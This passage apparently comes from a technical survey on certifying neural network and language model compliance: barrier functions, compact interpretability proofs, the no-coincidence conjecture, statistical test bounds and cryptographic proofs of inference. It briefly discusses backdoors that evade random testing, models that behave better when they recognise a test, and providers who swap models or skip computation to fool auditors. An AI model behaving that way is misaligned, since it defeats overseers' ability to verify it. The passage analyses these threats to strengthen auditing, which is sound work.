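- Keeping the speed leaves at least v(v + 1)/2 − v = v(v − 1)/2 metres, the limit for speed v.
- Braking leaves at least v(v − 1)/2 − (v − 1) = (v − 1)(v − 2)/2 metres, the limit for speed v − 1.

From d = 20 and v = 5, for example, the train keeps its speed for two seconds, then brakes and stops exactly at the barrier. If passengers can also pull an emergency brake in any second, there are 2⁶⁰ possible sequences of pulls in a minute. The third line covers them all, because it assumes only the invariant.

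Now suppose a trained network chooses the action. The checker must confirm that the network's choice preserves the invariant in every state that satisfies it. If distances are whole numbers up to 100, there are 1,060 such states, so 1,060 runs of the network are enough to check this for journeys of any length.

A system with n bits of memory may have 2ⁿ states to check, so the one-step claim can itself need a long proof. It is a coNP claim, because a single state and its successor can refute it. Without an invariant, deciding whether such a system can ever reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete. Every safe finite system has an invariant, namely the set of states it can reach, but that set may have no short description. If every safe system had a short invariant, PSPACE would equal Σ2, the class that contains the search for backdoor triggers. Theorists consider this unlikely.

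### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Engineers often express an invariant as a number that must stay at or above 0. For the train, this number is B = d − v(v − 1)/2. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give three conditions for B to be a barrier function in a system that changes continuously. B must be at least 0 in every initial state, be below 0 in every unsafe state, and satisfy dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0 wherever B ≥ 0. The function α is increasing and α(0) = 0, so B may fall, but its rate of fall must shrink to 0 as B approaches 0.

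For example, suppose a tank overflows above level 10 and the controller makes the level x rise at a rate of (10 − x)/2. Let B = 10 − x, so dB/dt = −B/2. With α(B) = B, dB/dt + α(B) = B/2, which is nonnegative whenever B is, so the tank never overflows.

*Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) uses a version for a fixed number of steps, with the sign reversed so that high values mean danger. Suppose a function V is at most 0 in every initial state and at least 6 in every unsafe state. If V rises by less than 0.1 on each step, it stays below 6 for 60 steps, so the system reaches no unsafe state in that time. This certificate is easier to find than an invariant, but it covers only those 60 steps.

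A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a fixed point, because its value keeps falling until the system gets there. If a controller halves its error e on each step, e² is a Lyapunov function. Falling quantities can also prove liveness properties. Suppose a server answers one request per step in order of arrival. The number of requests ahead of any given request falls by 1 on each step, so every request eventually gets an answer. This proof takes only two lines, even though no finite run can refute the property.

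Finding a barrier function by hand takes expertise, so researchers train neural networks to be barrier functions. A learner adjusts the network until it meets the conditions on a sample of states. A verifier then searches all the states for one where a condition fails, and the learner adds any such state to its sample and retrains the network. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the barrier function is a valid certificate even if the learner is unreliable.

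The verifier must cover a whole region of states, though it never examines a long run. Henzinger and colleagues describe a simple method that checks the conditions on a grid fine enough that the error between points doesn't matter. If this takes 100 points along each dimension, a system described by six numbers needs 10¹² points, while a single run needs only about 100. They therefore check the certificate while the system operates. At each step, their monitor predicts the region the system could reach in the next few seconds and verifies the barrier conditions only there. If a condition fails, it warns the system in time to switch to a fail-safe. They tested the monitor on a simulated satellite docking task. The monitor certifies only those few seconds, and it relies on the fail-safe working.

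All these proofs also assume that the equations describe the real system. The train's proof assumes that braking always lowers the speed by 1, which may be false on wet rails. As Kang and Kim put it, a proof of safety moves the remaining risk elsewhere. Rickard and colleagues avoid equations by learning a certificate from recorded trajectories, but their guarantee only bounds the probability that the certificate fails on a new trajectory.

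### Compliance by construction

A developer can also choose an architecture that guarantees compliance whatever weights training produces. Some architectures guarantee monotonicity, for example, even though deciding whether an arbitrary ReLU network is monotone is coNP-complete.

A certificate that a credit score never falls as debt rises can consist of one mark for each unit that depends on debt. The mark is "up" if the unit's value never falls when debt rises, and "down" if it never rises. Debt itself is "up". A unit qualifies as "up" if its weights from "up" units are all at least 0 and its weights from "down" units are all at most 0. For "down", the signs are reversed. ReLU preserves the marks because it is a nondecreasing function. If the output qualifies as "up", the network is monotone in debt. The checker reads each weight once.

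The earlier scoring network, s = d + g − 2 ReLU(d − 3), correctly fails this test because the score falls when d rises above 3. The test also rejects some monotone networks. For example, d − ½ ReLU(d − 3) never falls, but it fails because an "up" unit has a negative weight. The developer can rewrite the function as ½ d + 3/2 − ½ ReLU(3 − d), which passes because the unit is now "down". Requiring all weights to be non-negative is more restrictive, because such a ReLU network can compute only convex functions, so its score could never level off as debt grows.

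A network's design can guarantee other properties too. A ReLU network is convex if all the weights after its first layer are non-negative. If a network never receives an applicant's sex as an input, changing the sex cannot change the decision, although other inputs may still reveal it. To enforce an output bound, the developer can add a final layer. In the running example with units a, b and c, the output 1/2 − ReLU(1/2 − c) equals c when c is at most 1/2, and 1/2 otherwise. The new output complies for any weights in the earlier layers, but 1/2 may not be a good answer on the inputs where c was above 1/2.

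This approach works only if the developer can turn the property into a condition on the architecture. Nobody knows which weight signs would stop a language model from helping a burglar.

### Proofs from a network's mechanism

An ordinary trained network has no built-in guarantee, but researchers can sometimes work out how it computes its answers, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns the results into proofs. Each proof combines a program that reads the weights and returns a number with a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof, so the paper measures the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run.

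Gross and colleagues trained 151 small Transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention layer, which takes a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million possible inputs. They found that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, and then copy whatever they attend to.

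The "cubic" proof relies on attention being an average. For the input (10, 50, 20, 30), the answer should be 50. The attention that does not go to 50 or to the last number, 30, is spread over 10 and 20, and in the worst case it all goes to whichever harms the output more. The checker therefore needs to test only inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Shorter proofs avoid testing even these inputs one by one, by bounding parts of the network separately.

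| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the mean trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplified matrices | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Simplified matrices, cruder error bound | 2²² (4 million) | 0.0003% |

The mean trick shows how much a bound can depend on how a function is split into terms. Suppose y and z are each 0 or 1, and we bound the minimum of −10y + (10y + z) by minimizing the two terms separately. Their minima are −10 and 0, so the bound is −10, although the true minimum is 0. If we first move the average of the second term over z, which is 10y + 1/2, into the first term, the two terms become 1/2 and z − 1/2. Their minima add up to 0, the true minimum.

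The cubic proof takes about four million times less work than running every input, but it does not prove compliance in the sense used so far. A guarantee of 95.31% leaves about 787,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong, while the number it actually gets wrong averages about 13,000. Proving that a bad event never happens would require a bound of 100%. The method allows this in principle, because the score can be any formally specified measure.

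The main obstacle to shorter proofs is error that has no known structure. Any explanation leaves out small parts of the network, and the proof must allow for the worst way they could combine. For example, 100 random errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 10 in size, but the worst case is 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices and multiplied the results, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why random errors fail to build up across layers.

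### A verifier that does not trust the explanation

The verifier in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) takes a model's weights and a written explanation as input, and returns a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is false, so a supplier who submits a wrong explanation gets a weak but still valid guarantee.

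They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 inputs. Their explanation assigns each unit a role in a symmetric calculation, and the verifier works as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It runs the idealised network once to find its margin, meaning how far the right answer's score exceeds the best wrong answer's. By symmetry, the margin is the same for every input.
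3. For each input, it bounds how much of this margin the real network can lose. The loss is at most the largest change in any wrong answer's score plus the fall in the right answer's score.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than this bound, since the real network must be right on all of them.

Suppose the margin is 5, the right answer's score falls by at most 2 and no wrong answer's score rises by more than 2. The margin then shrinks by at most 4, so the real network is right on that input. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but for roughly half the guarantee was about 0%. Wu and colleagues found that in many of these failures the network did not follow their explanation. An earlier explanation of the same networks gave a guarantee of 0% every time.

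A good guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor one is only weak evidence against it, since the verifier's bounds may be too pessimistic about the parts the explanation leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to measure the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation. A threefold speedup is small, but it should grow with the size of the problem, because the time to run every input grows with the cube of the number of rearrangements, while the verifier's time grows with the square.

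### Language models

Nobody appears to have produced a useful compact proof for a whole language model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches automatically for the circuits inside a network that explain its behaviour, with provable guarantees. The method relies on the verifier α,β-CROWN and shares that verifier's limits, so the experiments use standard benchmarks from the verification competition.

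Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study a step that such a proof would probably need. Researchers usually explain a language model through a simpler stand-in for one layer, such as a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the layer's values from a few active "features" with human-readable labels. Ladner and Althoff compute guaranteed bounds on how much the stand-in can differ from the real layer when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms.

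For OpenAI's GPT-2, the bound was below 1 in an early layer, about as large as the changes the synonyms caused in the model itself. The bound grew in later layers, but attacks also found larger errors there, so the growth is not just a weakness of the verifier. Retraining the stand-in for one middle layer with verification in mind cut the bound by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 most active features.

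Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of the sentences after a single synonym swap. Each guarantee also covers only one layer. Verifiers can't yet carry a set of possible inputs through the full model, so Ladner and Althoff built a separate set for each layer from examples. Their bounds therefore don't combine into a proof about the model's output.

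### The no-coincidence conjecture

If unstructured errors are the obstacle, an auditor might settle for a certificate that explains why a system probably complies. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* asks whether such certificates always exist. (The center also funded the study by Gross and colleagues.) The paper starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, there ought to be an explanation.

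The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can also run backwards. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. It has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
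- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no π makes V accept.

A random circuit has n² layers, each with n randomly chosen gates on three bits, and random wiring.

If a random circuit behaves like a random shuffle of its inputs, it would have property P only by coincidence. With n = 10, there are 2²⁰ inputs that end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too. We would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and the fact that it flips the last n bits completely explains why P holds.

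Counting suggests that almost no circuit of modest size has P by accident. For n = 20, there are at most about 2 to the power 231,000 random circuits of this type, and each has P by accident with probability about 2 to the power −1,500,000. Accidents become likely only at roughly 2ⁿ gates, and V could test every input of a circuit that large in time polynomial in the circuit's size.

The center first tried simpler properties, such as "the circuit always outputs 1". That property failed for two reasons. V needed no advice because it could test a few random inputs, and many natural kinds of random circuit almost always compute a constant, so having the property is not a coincidence.

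### Why an accepted explanation is weaker than a proof

Unlike a proof checker, which never accepts a false claim, V may accept circuits that lack P, provided they make up at most about 1% of random circuits. The center gives an example in which this is unavoidable. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. For each setting of the first n bits, 2ⁿ inputs end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. About 37% (1/e) of such circuits therefore have P. The only available explanation for P is that the first n bits do not change, but this is equally true of the other 63%, so V presumably has to accept them all.

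This weakness is serious for an auditor because the 99% condition concerns random circuits, and suppliers do not choose their systems at random. A dishonest supplier could look for a circuit that has a violation but that V still accepts.

If V had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, because deciding P is coNP-complete. Hardness follows because any ordinary circuit D with a yes/no output can be converted into a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of bits x, y and z. The new circuit leaves them alone if D(x) is "yes" and flips every bit of z if D(x) is "no". An input with z = 0 keeps its final zeros exactly when D(x) is "yes", so the new circuit has P exactly when D never answers "yes". (The center's footnote says "satisfiable" where it should say "unsatisfiable".) The conjecture is plausible to people who believe that NP and coNP differ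 because it allows errors on 1% of random circuits.

### Random neural networks as a test case

The center cares about neural networks and uses circuits as a simplified substitute for them. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), Dunbar and Aaronson look for random neural networks that behave like random functions. They find that when networks are very wide and their weights are suitably scaled, outputs on different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its average over a standard normal input is 0.

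ReLU fails this condition because it is never negative. Suppose two inputs produce values with correlation 0.5 in one layer. In the next three layers of a very wide ReLU network, the correlation rises to 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74, so a deep network treats all inputs nearly alike. If we subtract 1/√(2π), about 0.4, from ReLU, its average becomes 0, and the correlation falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29. This shifted ReLU meets the condition, and so does tanh.

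Dunbar and Aaronson propose a new rare property for such networks, that no input in some set gives an output whose entries are all negative. If the output has ten entries, each input has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an all-negative output. We would expect about 98 of these among 100,000 inputs, so finding none would need an explanation.

Their theorem is a first step. It ignores some small effects of finite width, and for most activation functions the width must grow exponentially with the depth. It also covers a fixed set of inputs, but the property is hard to check only when there are too many inputs to test one by one. Finally, it describes networks before training, while an auditor has to check trained ones.

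### Doubts about the conjecture

Some doubts are about the assumption that random circuits look random. Jacob Hilton of the center thinks P is very probably rare among random reversible circuits, but writes that the center would have to abandon the conjecture if it were not. Dunbar and Aaronson cite *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (2025), which proves that the outputs of such circuits are nearly independent.

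Hilton also notes a limit to the principle. If it takes ten bits to specify a possibility that ought to occur 1% of the time, there are 1,024 such possibilities, and about ten should occur without any reason.

*refuting NCP* predicts that the principle holds for roughly compressible systems, but not in general. However, the notes test this on earlier formulations, and their author later marked that evidence as not counting. The center suspects that the conjecture, if true, can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by pure chance. The conjecture may therefore never be proved, although someone might still find a verifier that seems to work. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that the conjecture can be strengthened under a plausible extra assumption.

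Even if the conjecture is true, the auditor still has to find π. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Whoever scrambled a network could still supply the advice by revealing the original network and their random choices, but an auditor could not work it out from the weights. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes watching the training process and recording structure as it appears.

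Much of the center's recent work concerns estimates instead of certificates. Its "matching sampling principle" is the claim that, for any architecture, some method that reads the weights can estimate a network's average behaviour at least as well as running it on random inputs, on average over random weights. The researcher reports a method that beats random sampling for simple feed-forward networks. Progress on structure is slower, and the researcher acknowledges that the center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example.

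### Certificates for one prediction

Sometimes an auditor only needs to know whether one answer is right. *Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) shows how to certify a single prediction with a few training examples. Suppose the correct rule belongs to a known class H of classifiers, and at most b of the training examples have errors. A subset of the training data certifies that the input x has label y if every classifier in H that makes at most b mistakes on the subset gives x the label y. The correct rule is one of these classifiers, so y is the correct label.

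Let H be the linear rules, which answer 1 when w·x > θ, and let b be 0. Suppose the training data include the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), all with label 1, and the new input is (1, 1). Because

(1, 1) = ½ (0, 0) + ¼ (4, 0) + ¼ (0, 4),

its value of w·x is the same weighted average of the values at the three points. If all three are above θ, so is the average, and every linear rule that fits the data labels (1, 1) as 1. Carathéodory's theorem states that if x is a weighted average of any number of points in d dimensions, it is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them. So three examples are always enough in two dimensions, and at most 785 for a 784-pixel image.

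The label can also be forced when x lies outside the region covered by the positive examples. On a line, if 1 has label 0 and 3 has label 1, any linear rule must give 5 the label 1. Kirchberger's theorem from the section on runs shows that d + 1 examples are enough here too. If the data force the label, then the data together with x under the opposite label fit no linear rule. By the theorem, some d + 2 of these points also fit no linear rule. One of them must be x, because the data alone fit the correct rule, so the other d + 1 force the label.

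Errors in the data make certificates longer. If b = 1, the three points above no longer prove that (1, 1) is labeled 1, because a rule could get one of them wrong and also label (1, 1) as 0. Two separate triangles around (1, 1) would be enough, since a rule that makes at most one mistake must get every corner of one triangle right. Blum and colleagues define the robust hollow star number, which is exactly the worst-case size of the smallest certificate for any class H and any b. They also show how much training data is needed before a given input has a certificate.

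The certificate guarantees the label only if both assumptions hold, and neither can be checked from the certificate. If the correct rule is not linear, the point (1, 1) might have label 0. An attacker who can insert more than b false examples can forge a certificate for a wrong label. Enlarging H makes the first assumption more likely to hold, but fewer inputs then have certificates. If H contained every function, no set of examples could force the label of an input that is not among them, because some function in H would fit all the examples and give that input the opposite label.

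## Statistical and cryptographic certificates

An auditor who cannot get a proof covering every case can settle for a weaker claim, such as that violations are rare among randomly drawn inputs or that a false statement would have passed the check with only a tiny probability. Certificates for such claims can be short even when every exact proof is very long.

### Clean random tests

Suppose an auditor draws n inputs independently from some distribution, such as the requests a system receives in use, and none of them produces a violation. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). This is below 5% when p exceeds (ln 20)/n, or about 3/n. The auditor can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is at most about 3/n.

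At 95% confidence, 3,000 clean tests show a violation rate of at most 0.1%, and showing a rate of at most one in a million takes about three million clean tests. The number of tests does not depend on the size of the system, so 3,000 are enough for a 21-unit network or a language model. The 95% describes the procedure, which has at most a 5% chance of passing a system whose rate is above the limit.

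The calculation assumes that the auditor tests one system, chosen before the test cases are drawn. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) uses the same argument for many candidates. If a developer has 1,000 candidate systems and submits any that passes, the auditor must keep each bad system's chance of passing below 5%/1,000 to keep the total below 5%. The limit then rises from 3/n to about 9.9/n, so 3,000 clean tests show only that the violation rate is at most 0.33%.

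Tests that find no violations also do not show how far below 3/n the violation rate is. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) studies how to estimate the number of violating inputs to within a chosen factor, such as 1.5. Sampling cannot do this in general, because if one input in 2¹⁰⁰ is a violation, a practical sample will almost certainly miss it and the result will look the same as for a system with no violations. The paper shows that no method can always produce such an estimate quickly unless randomised programs can solve every NP problem quickly.

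NPAQ uses a logic solver to estimate the number of violating inputs. It divides these inputs at random into small groups, counts one group and multiplies by the number of groups. It solved 97.1% of 1,056 problems within 24 hours each, but the networks were small, with at most 51,410 parameters, and their weights were all +1 or −1.

### Chosen inputs and recognisable tests

A bound on the violation rate does not protect against someone who chooses the inputs, because an attacker needs only one violating input and can send it as often as they like. If a planted backdoor responds to a particular 64-bit pattern, a random input contains the pattern with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. Three million random tests will almost certainly reveal no violation, although whoever planted the backdoor can cause one at any time.

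Even honest use can break the assumption of random inputs. Balcan and colleagues consider a program that checks the reasoning of a language model. If the checker rejects a step, the model tries another until the checker accepts. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 1% of faulty attempts. After 100 independent faulty attempts, the chance that it has accepted at least one is 63%. They therefore study a stronger goal, a checker that, for most randomly drawn problems, accepts no faulty reasoning, whatever the model produces.

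Random tests also measure only how a system behaves during testing. If a language model recognises a test by its format or an artificial-looking file system, and behaves better as a result, the bound applies only to its behaviour in tests. An auditor can avoid this by sampling recorded requests from actual use, but dangerous requests may be so rare that the sample contains none.

### The gap between two groups

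A rule might allow two groups' approval rates to differ by at most five percentage points. Because the rule concerns rates, no fixed number of runs can refute it with certainty, but a random sample can test it statistically. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) derives the sample size from Hoeffding's inequality. If n people are sampled from each group, the chance that either measured rate is off by δ or more is at most 4e^(−2nδ²). When both rates are off by less than δ, the measured gap is off by less than 2δ.

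For 95% confidence, n must be at least ln(80)/(2δ²), or about 2.19/δ².

| Error in the measured gap | People needed from each group |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | about 3,500 |
| 2 percentage points | about 21,900 |
| 1 percentage point | about 87,600 |

If the margin of error is two points, the auditor needs to measure a gap of at most three points to certify that the true gap is at most five. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people, whereas halving the upper limit on a violation rate when no test finds a violation takes only twice as many.

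These sizes are cautious because they hold for any approval rates. The usual normal approximation gives about 4,800 people per group for an error of two points. If the smaller group makes up 5% of applicants, a plain random sample needs about 438,000 people to include 21,900 from that group, so sampling each group separately needs far fewer people.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses random samples to guarantee that no small change to a given input will change the classifier's label. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If the input moves by a distance r, the noise distributions around the old and new inputs still overlap, which limits how far the label's probability can fall. If the probability was P before the move, it is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − r/σ)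 afterwards, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This bound is above 1/2 as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(P).

For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and a first batch of noisy copies suggests the label "cat". If 1,000 further copies all get the label "cat", then P is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, by the 3/n bound. The safe distance is then 0.5 × 2.75, or about 1.37. Distance is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

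This guarantee holds against an adversary who chooses the change, because the adversary does not control the noise. But it covers only one input and applies to the smoothed classifier, which may be less accurate than the original network. The certified label may also be wrong. *Certified but fooled breaking certified defenses with ghost certificates* (2026) examines the possibility that an attacker could craft an input that gets a certificate for a false label.

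### Questioning a powerful prover

In an interactive proof, a checker asks a prover random questions. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. An honest prover can always convince the checker of a true claim, but no prover can convince it of a false claim with more than a tiny probability.

Take the claim that no assignment satisfies the formula "(p or q) and (not p) and (not q)". The following polynomial equals 1 at any satisfying assignment and 0 at any other:

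g(p, q) = (p + q − pq)(1 − p)(1 − q)

The claim is therefore that g adds up to 0 over the four assignments of 0s and 1s. The sumcheck protocol checks it like this:

1. The prover sends a polynomial in p, supposedly g(p, 0) + g(p, 1). An honest prover sends p(1 − p).
2. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 0, then picks a random number, say p = 5. The polynomial gives 5 × (−4) = −20.
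3. The prover sends a polynomial in q, supposedly g(5, q). An honest prover sends −4(5 − 4q)(1 − q). The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1, which are −20 and 0, add up to −20.
4. The checker picks another random number, say q = 3. The polynomial gives −56. The checker computes g(5, 3) directly and also gets −56.

If the claim were false, the values of the true polynomial in step 1 would not add up to 0, so the prover would have to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a random p almost certainly leaves the prover with another false claim, now about fewer variables. This repeats until the checker computes g itself and can see that the last claim is false. Real protocols do the arithmetic modulo a large prime.

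For a formula with 300 variables and 1,200 clauses, the prime must be above 2³⁰⁰, because the formula could have that many satisfying assignments. The prover sends about 3,900 numbers, or roughly 150 kilobytes, and the verifier accepts a false claim with probability about 2⁻²⁸⁸. The clause-counting network for such a formula stays within its output bound on every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so the same exchange verifies that the network complies.

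Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a polynomial-time checker can verify claims by interaction exactly when they are in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE. These include every coNP claim and the claim that a system with n bits of memory never reaches a bad state, even if the system has no short invariant.

The checker's questions have to be unpredictable. A prover who knew in advance that the checker would pick p = 5 and q = 3 could prepare false polynomials that pass every test, so a transcript convinces only the person who chose the questions. The interactive proof is therefore consistent with the belief that some compliant networks have no short proof. The Fiat–Shamir method computes each question as a hash (a scrambled fingerprint) of the messages before it, which turns the transcript into a file that anyone can check. This file is a certificate in the sense used here, but it is sound only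 against provers with limited computing power.

### The prover's work

Interaction shortens the certificate but does not reduce the work of producing it. For the formula with 300 variables, the honest prover's first polynomial is a sum over all 2²⁹⁹ settings of the other variables, which no computer could calculate. Proving a claim about every input to a large network is usually infeasible for the same reason.

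Proving a claim takes much less work when the claim is about a computation that the prover can run. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that the work grows in proportion to the computation for provers based on sumcheck and the related GKR protocol, which checks a computation layer by layer. Proving one run of a network, or a few thousand runs, is therefore feasible.

Researchers have also applied interactive proofs to learning. In 2021, Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum and colleagues showed how a prover with plenty of data can convince a checker with little data that a classifier is close to the best in its class. For some classes, the checker needs far fewer labelled examples than it would need to learn a classifier itself. In 2024, Noga Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a model to prove each of its answers, for example by outputting the multipliers that certify a greatest common divisor.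 Balcan and colleagues note that the 2021 work gives a guarantee for most typical inputs, while the 2024 work gives one for each individual input.

### Commitments and proofs of inference

If a developer refuses to show an auditor the weights, cryptography can let the auditor check them without seeing them. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the weights and some random padding. Luck and colleagues state that the commitment must be hiding, so the string reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, so the developer cannot later find different weights that match the string.

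The developer can then prove statements about the committed weights. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for a language model. The provider publishes the model's architecture and a commitment to its weights. A user sends a prompt x, and the provider returns an output y with a proof. The user's checker accepts only if the published architecture, run on x with weights that match the commitment, gives y. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

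The prompt, the output, the commitment and the proof together form a witness of violation that anyone can check without the weights. Unlike a log, the witness is still valid after the provider retires the model. The statement must include the sampling seed, and the provider must not be able to choose it. Otherwise, it could try many seeds and return the output it preferred.

But only someone who has the weights can produce the proof, and a provider has no reason to prove its own violation after the fact. So the duty to supply proofs must be set in advance. A provider can attach a proof to every answer, or agree to prove any answer that an auditor later selects. Financial penalties can enforce such an agreement. In a scheme by Daniel Kang and colleagues, described by Luck and colleagues, the provider pays a deposit and loses it if it fails to prove the accuracy it promised.

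Commitments also tie a certificate of compliance to the deployed model. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, describe "fairwashing", in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and serves customers a biased one. If the auditor's certificate names a commitment, and every answer comes with a proof for the same commitment, the provider cannot switch models unnoticed.

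The certificate can be zero-knowledge. In FairProof, a system by Chhavi Yadav and colleagues, each client receives a proof of the model's output and a proven bound on how fairly the model treats inputs like theirs. In principle, a developer could also prove that the checker accepts some tree of case splits for the committed network, without revealing the tree or the weights.

Gong and colleagues point out that a proof of inference shows that an output came from the committed weights, but not that producing it took as much computation as the advertised model size suggests.

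### What the proofs cost

Until recently, proofs of inference were practical only for small models. The table gives proving times for systems from the last few years. The GPT-2 times are for a 32-thread processor, and the Sable and FlashProve times are for a single graphics processor (GPU).

| System | Model | Covered by one proof | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small | 16 tokens | 104 seconds |
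| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
| zkLLM | up to 13 billion parameters | one inference | under 15 minutes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | next token after a 1,024-token window | about 9 seconds, in batches of 24 |

The GPT-2 times are from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026). Solberg reports the times for Sable and the speed of FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. Committing to the weights is a separate step that the provider does once per model. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), it took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for a model with 13 billion.

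Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as its own engine takes to compute it. At public GPU prices, a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. The proof is about 135 megabytes, and one processor core checks it in 19 seconds. It is not zero-knowledge, so it suits models with public weights. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are about 19 megabytes, but by default it checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the window.

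These prices make it possible to combine proofs with random tests. At Sable's rates, proving the answers to 10,000 requests of 4,096 tokens would cost about $640 and take one GPU 11 days. The three million tests needed for a rate of one in a million would cost about $190,000 and take one GPU nearly nine years, although many GPUs could share the work.

The proofs cover only whole-number versions of the models, because floating-point results can vary from run to run and a proof needs a function with exact rules. On a standard Wikipedia text set, Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same most likely next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. If a provider serves the original but proves the whole-number version, the proof does not cover the model being served.

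### Checking a random part of the computation

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a way to prove claims about the floating-point model that actually runs. The provider records the intermediate values of a response and commits to them. A hash of the commitments then selects some blocks of the computation, and the provider proves only those blocks, within a tolerance for rounding.

As with clean random tests, if a fraction s of the computation is wrong, k random samples all miss it with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. But 95% confidence would be useless here, because the provider can privately redo the commitment until the hash picks blocks that happen to be correct. Song therefore allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. With s = 1/2, 105 samples keep the chance that any attempt succeeds to at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹. With s = 1/10, the same bound takes 691 samples. The method draws this many samples from each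 of three separate pools.

The default is s = 1/2, so a provider could skip nearly half of the computation, or replace nearly half of the tokens, in every response and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as switching to a smaller model, makes nearly every block wrong. The tolerance therefore seems reasonable for catching a provider who cuts costs, but it is less useful for a safety property, since one wrong token can turn a harmless command into a destructive one. A proof with this tolerance also cannot show that the committed model produced a particular bad sentence. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from one independent researcher. Proving a response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, in a weaker mode that needs an outside source of randomness.

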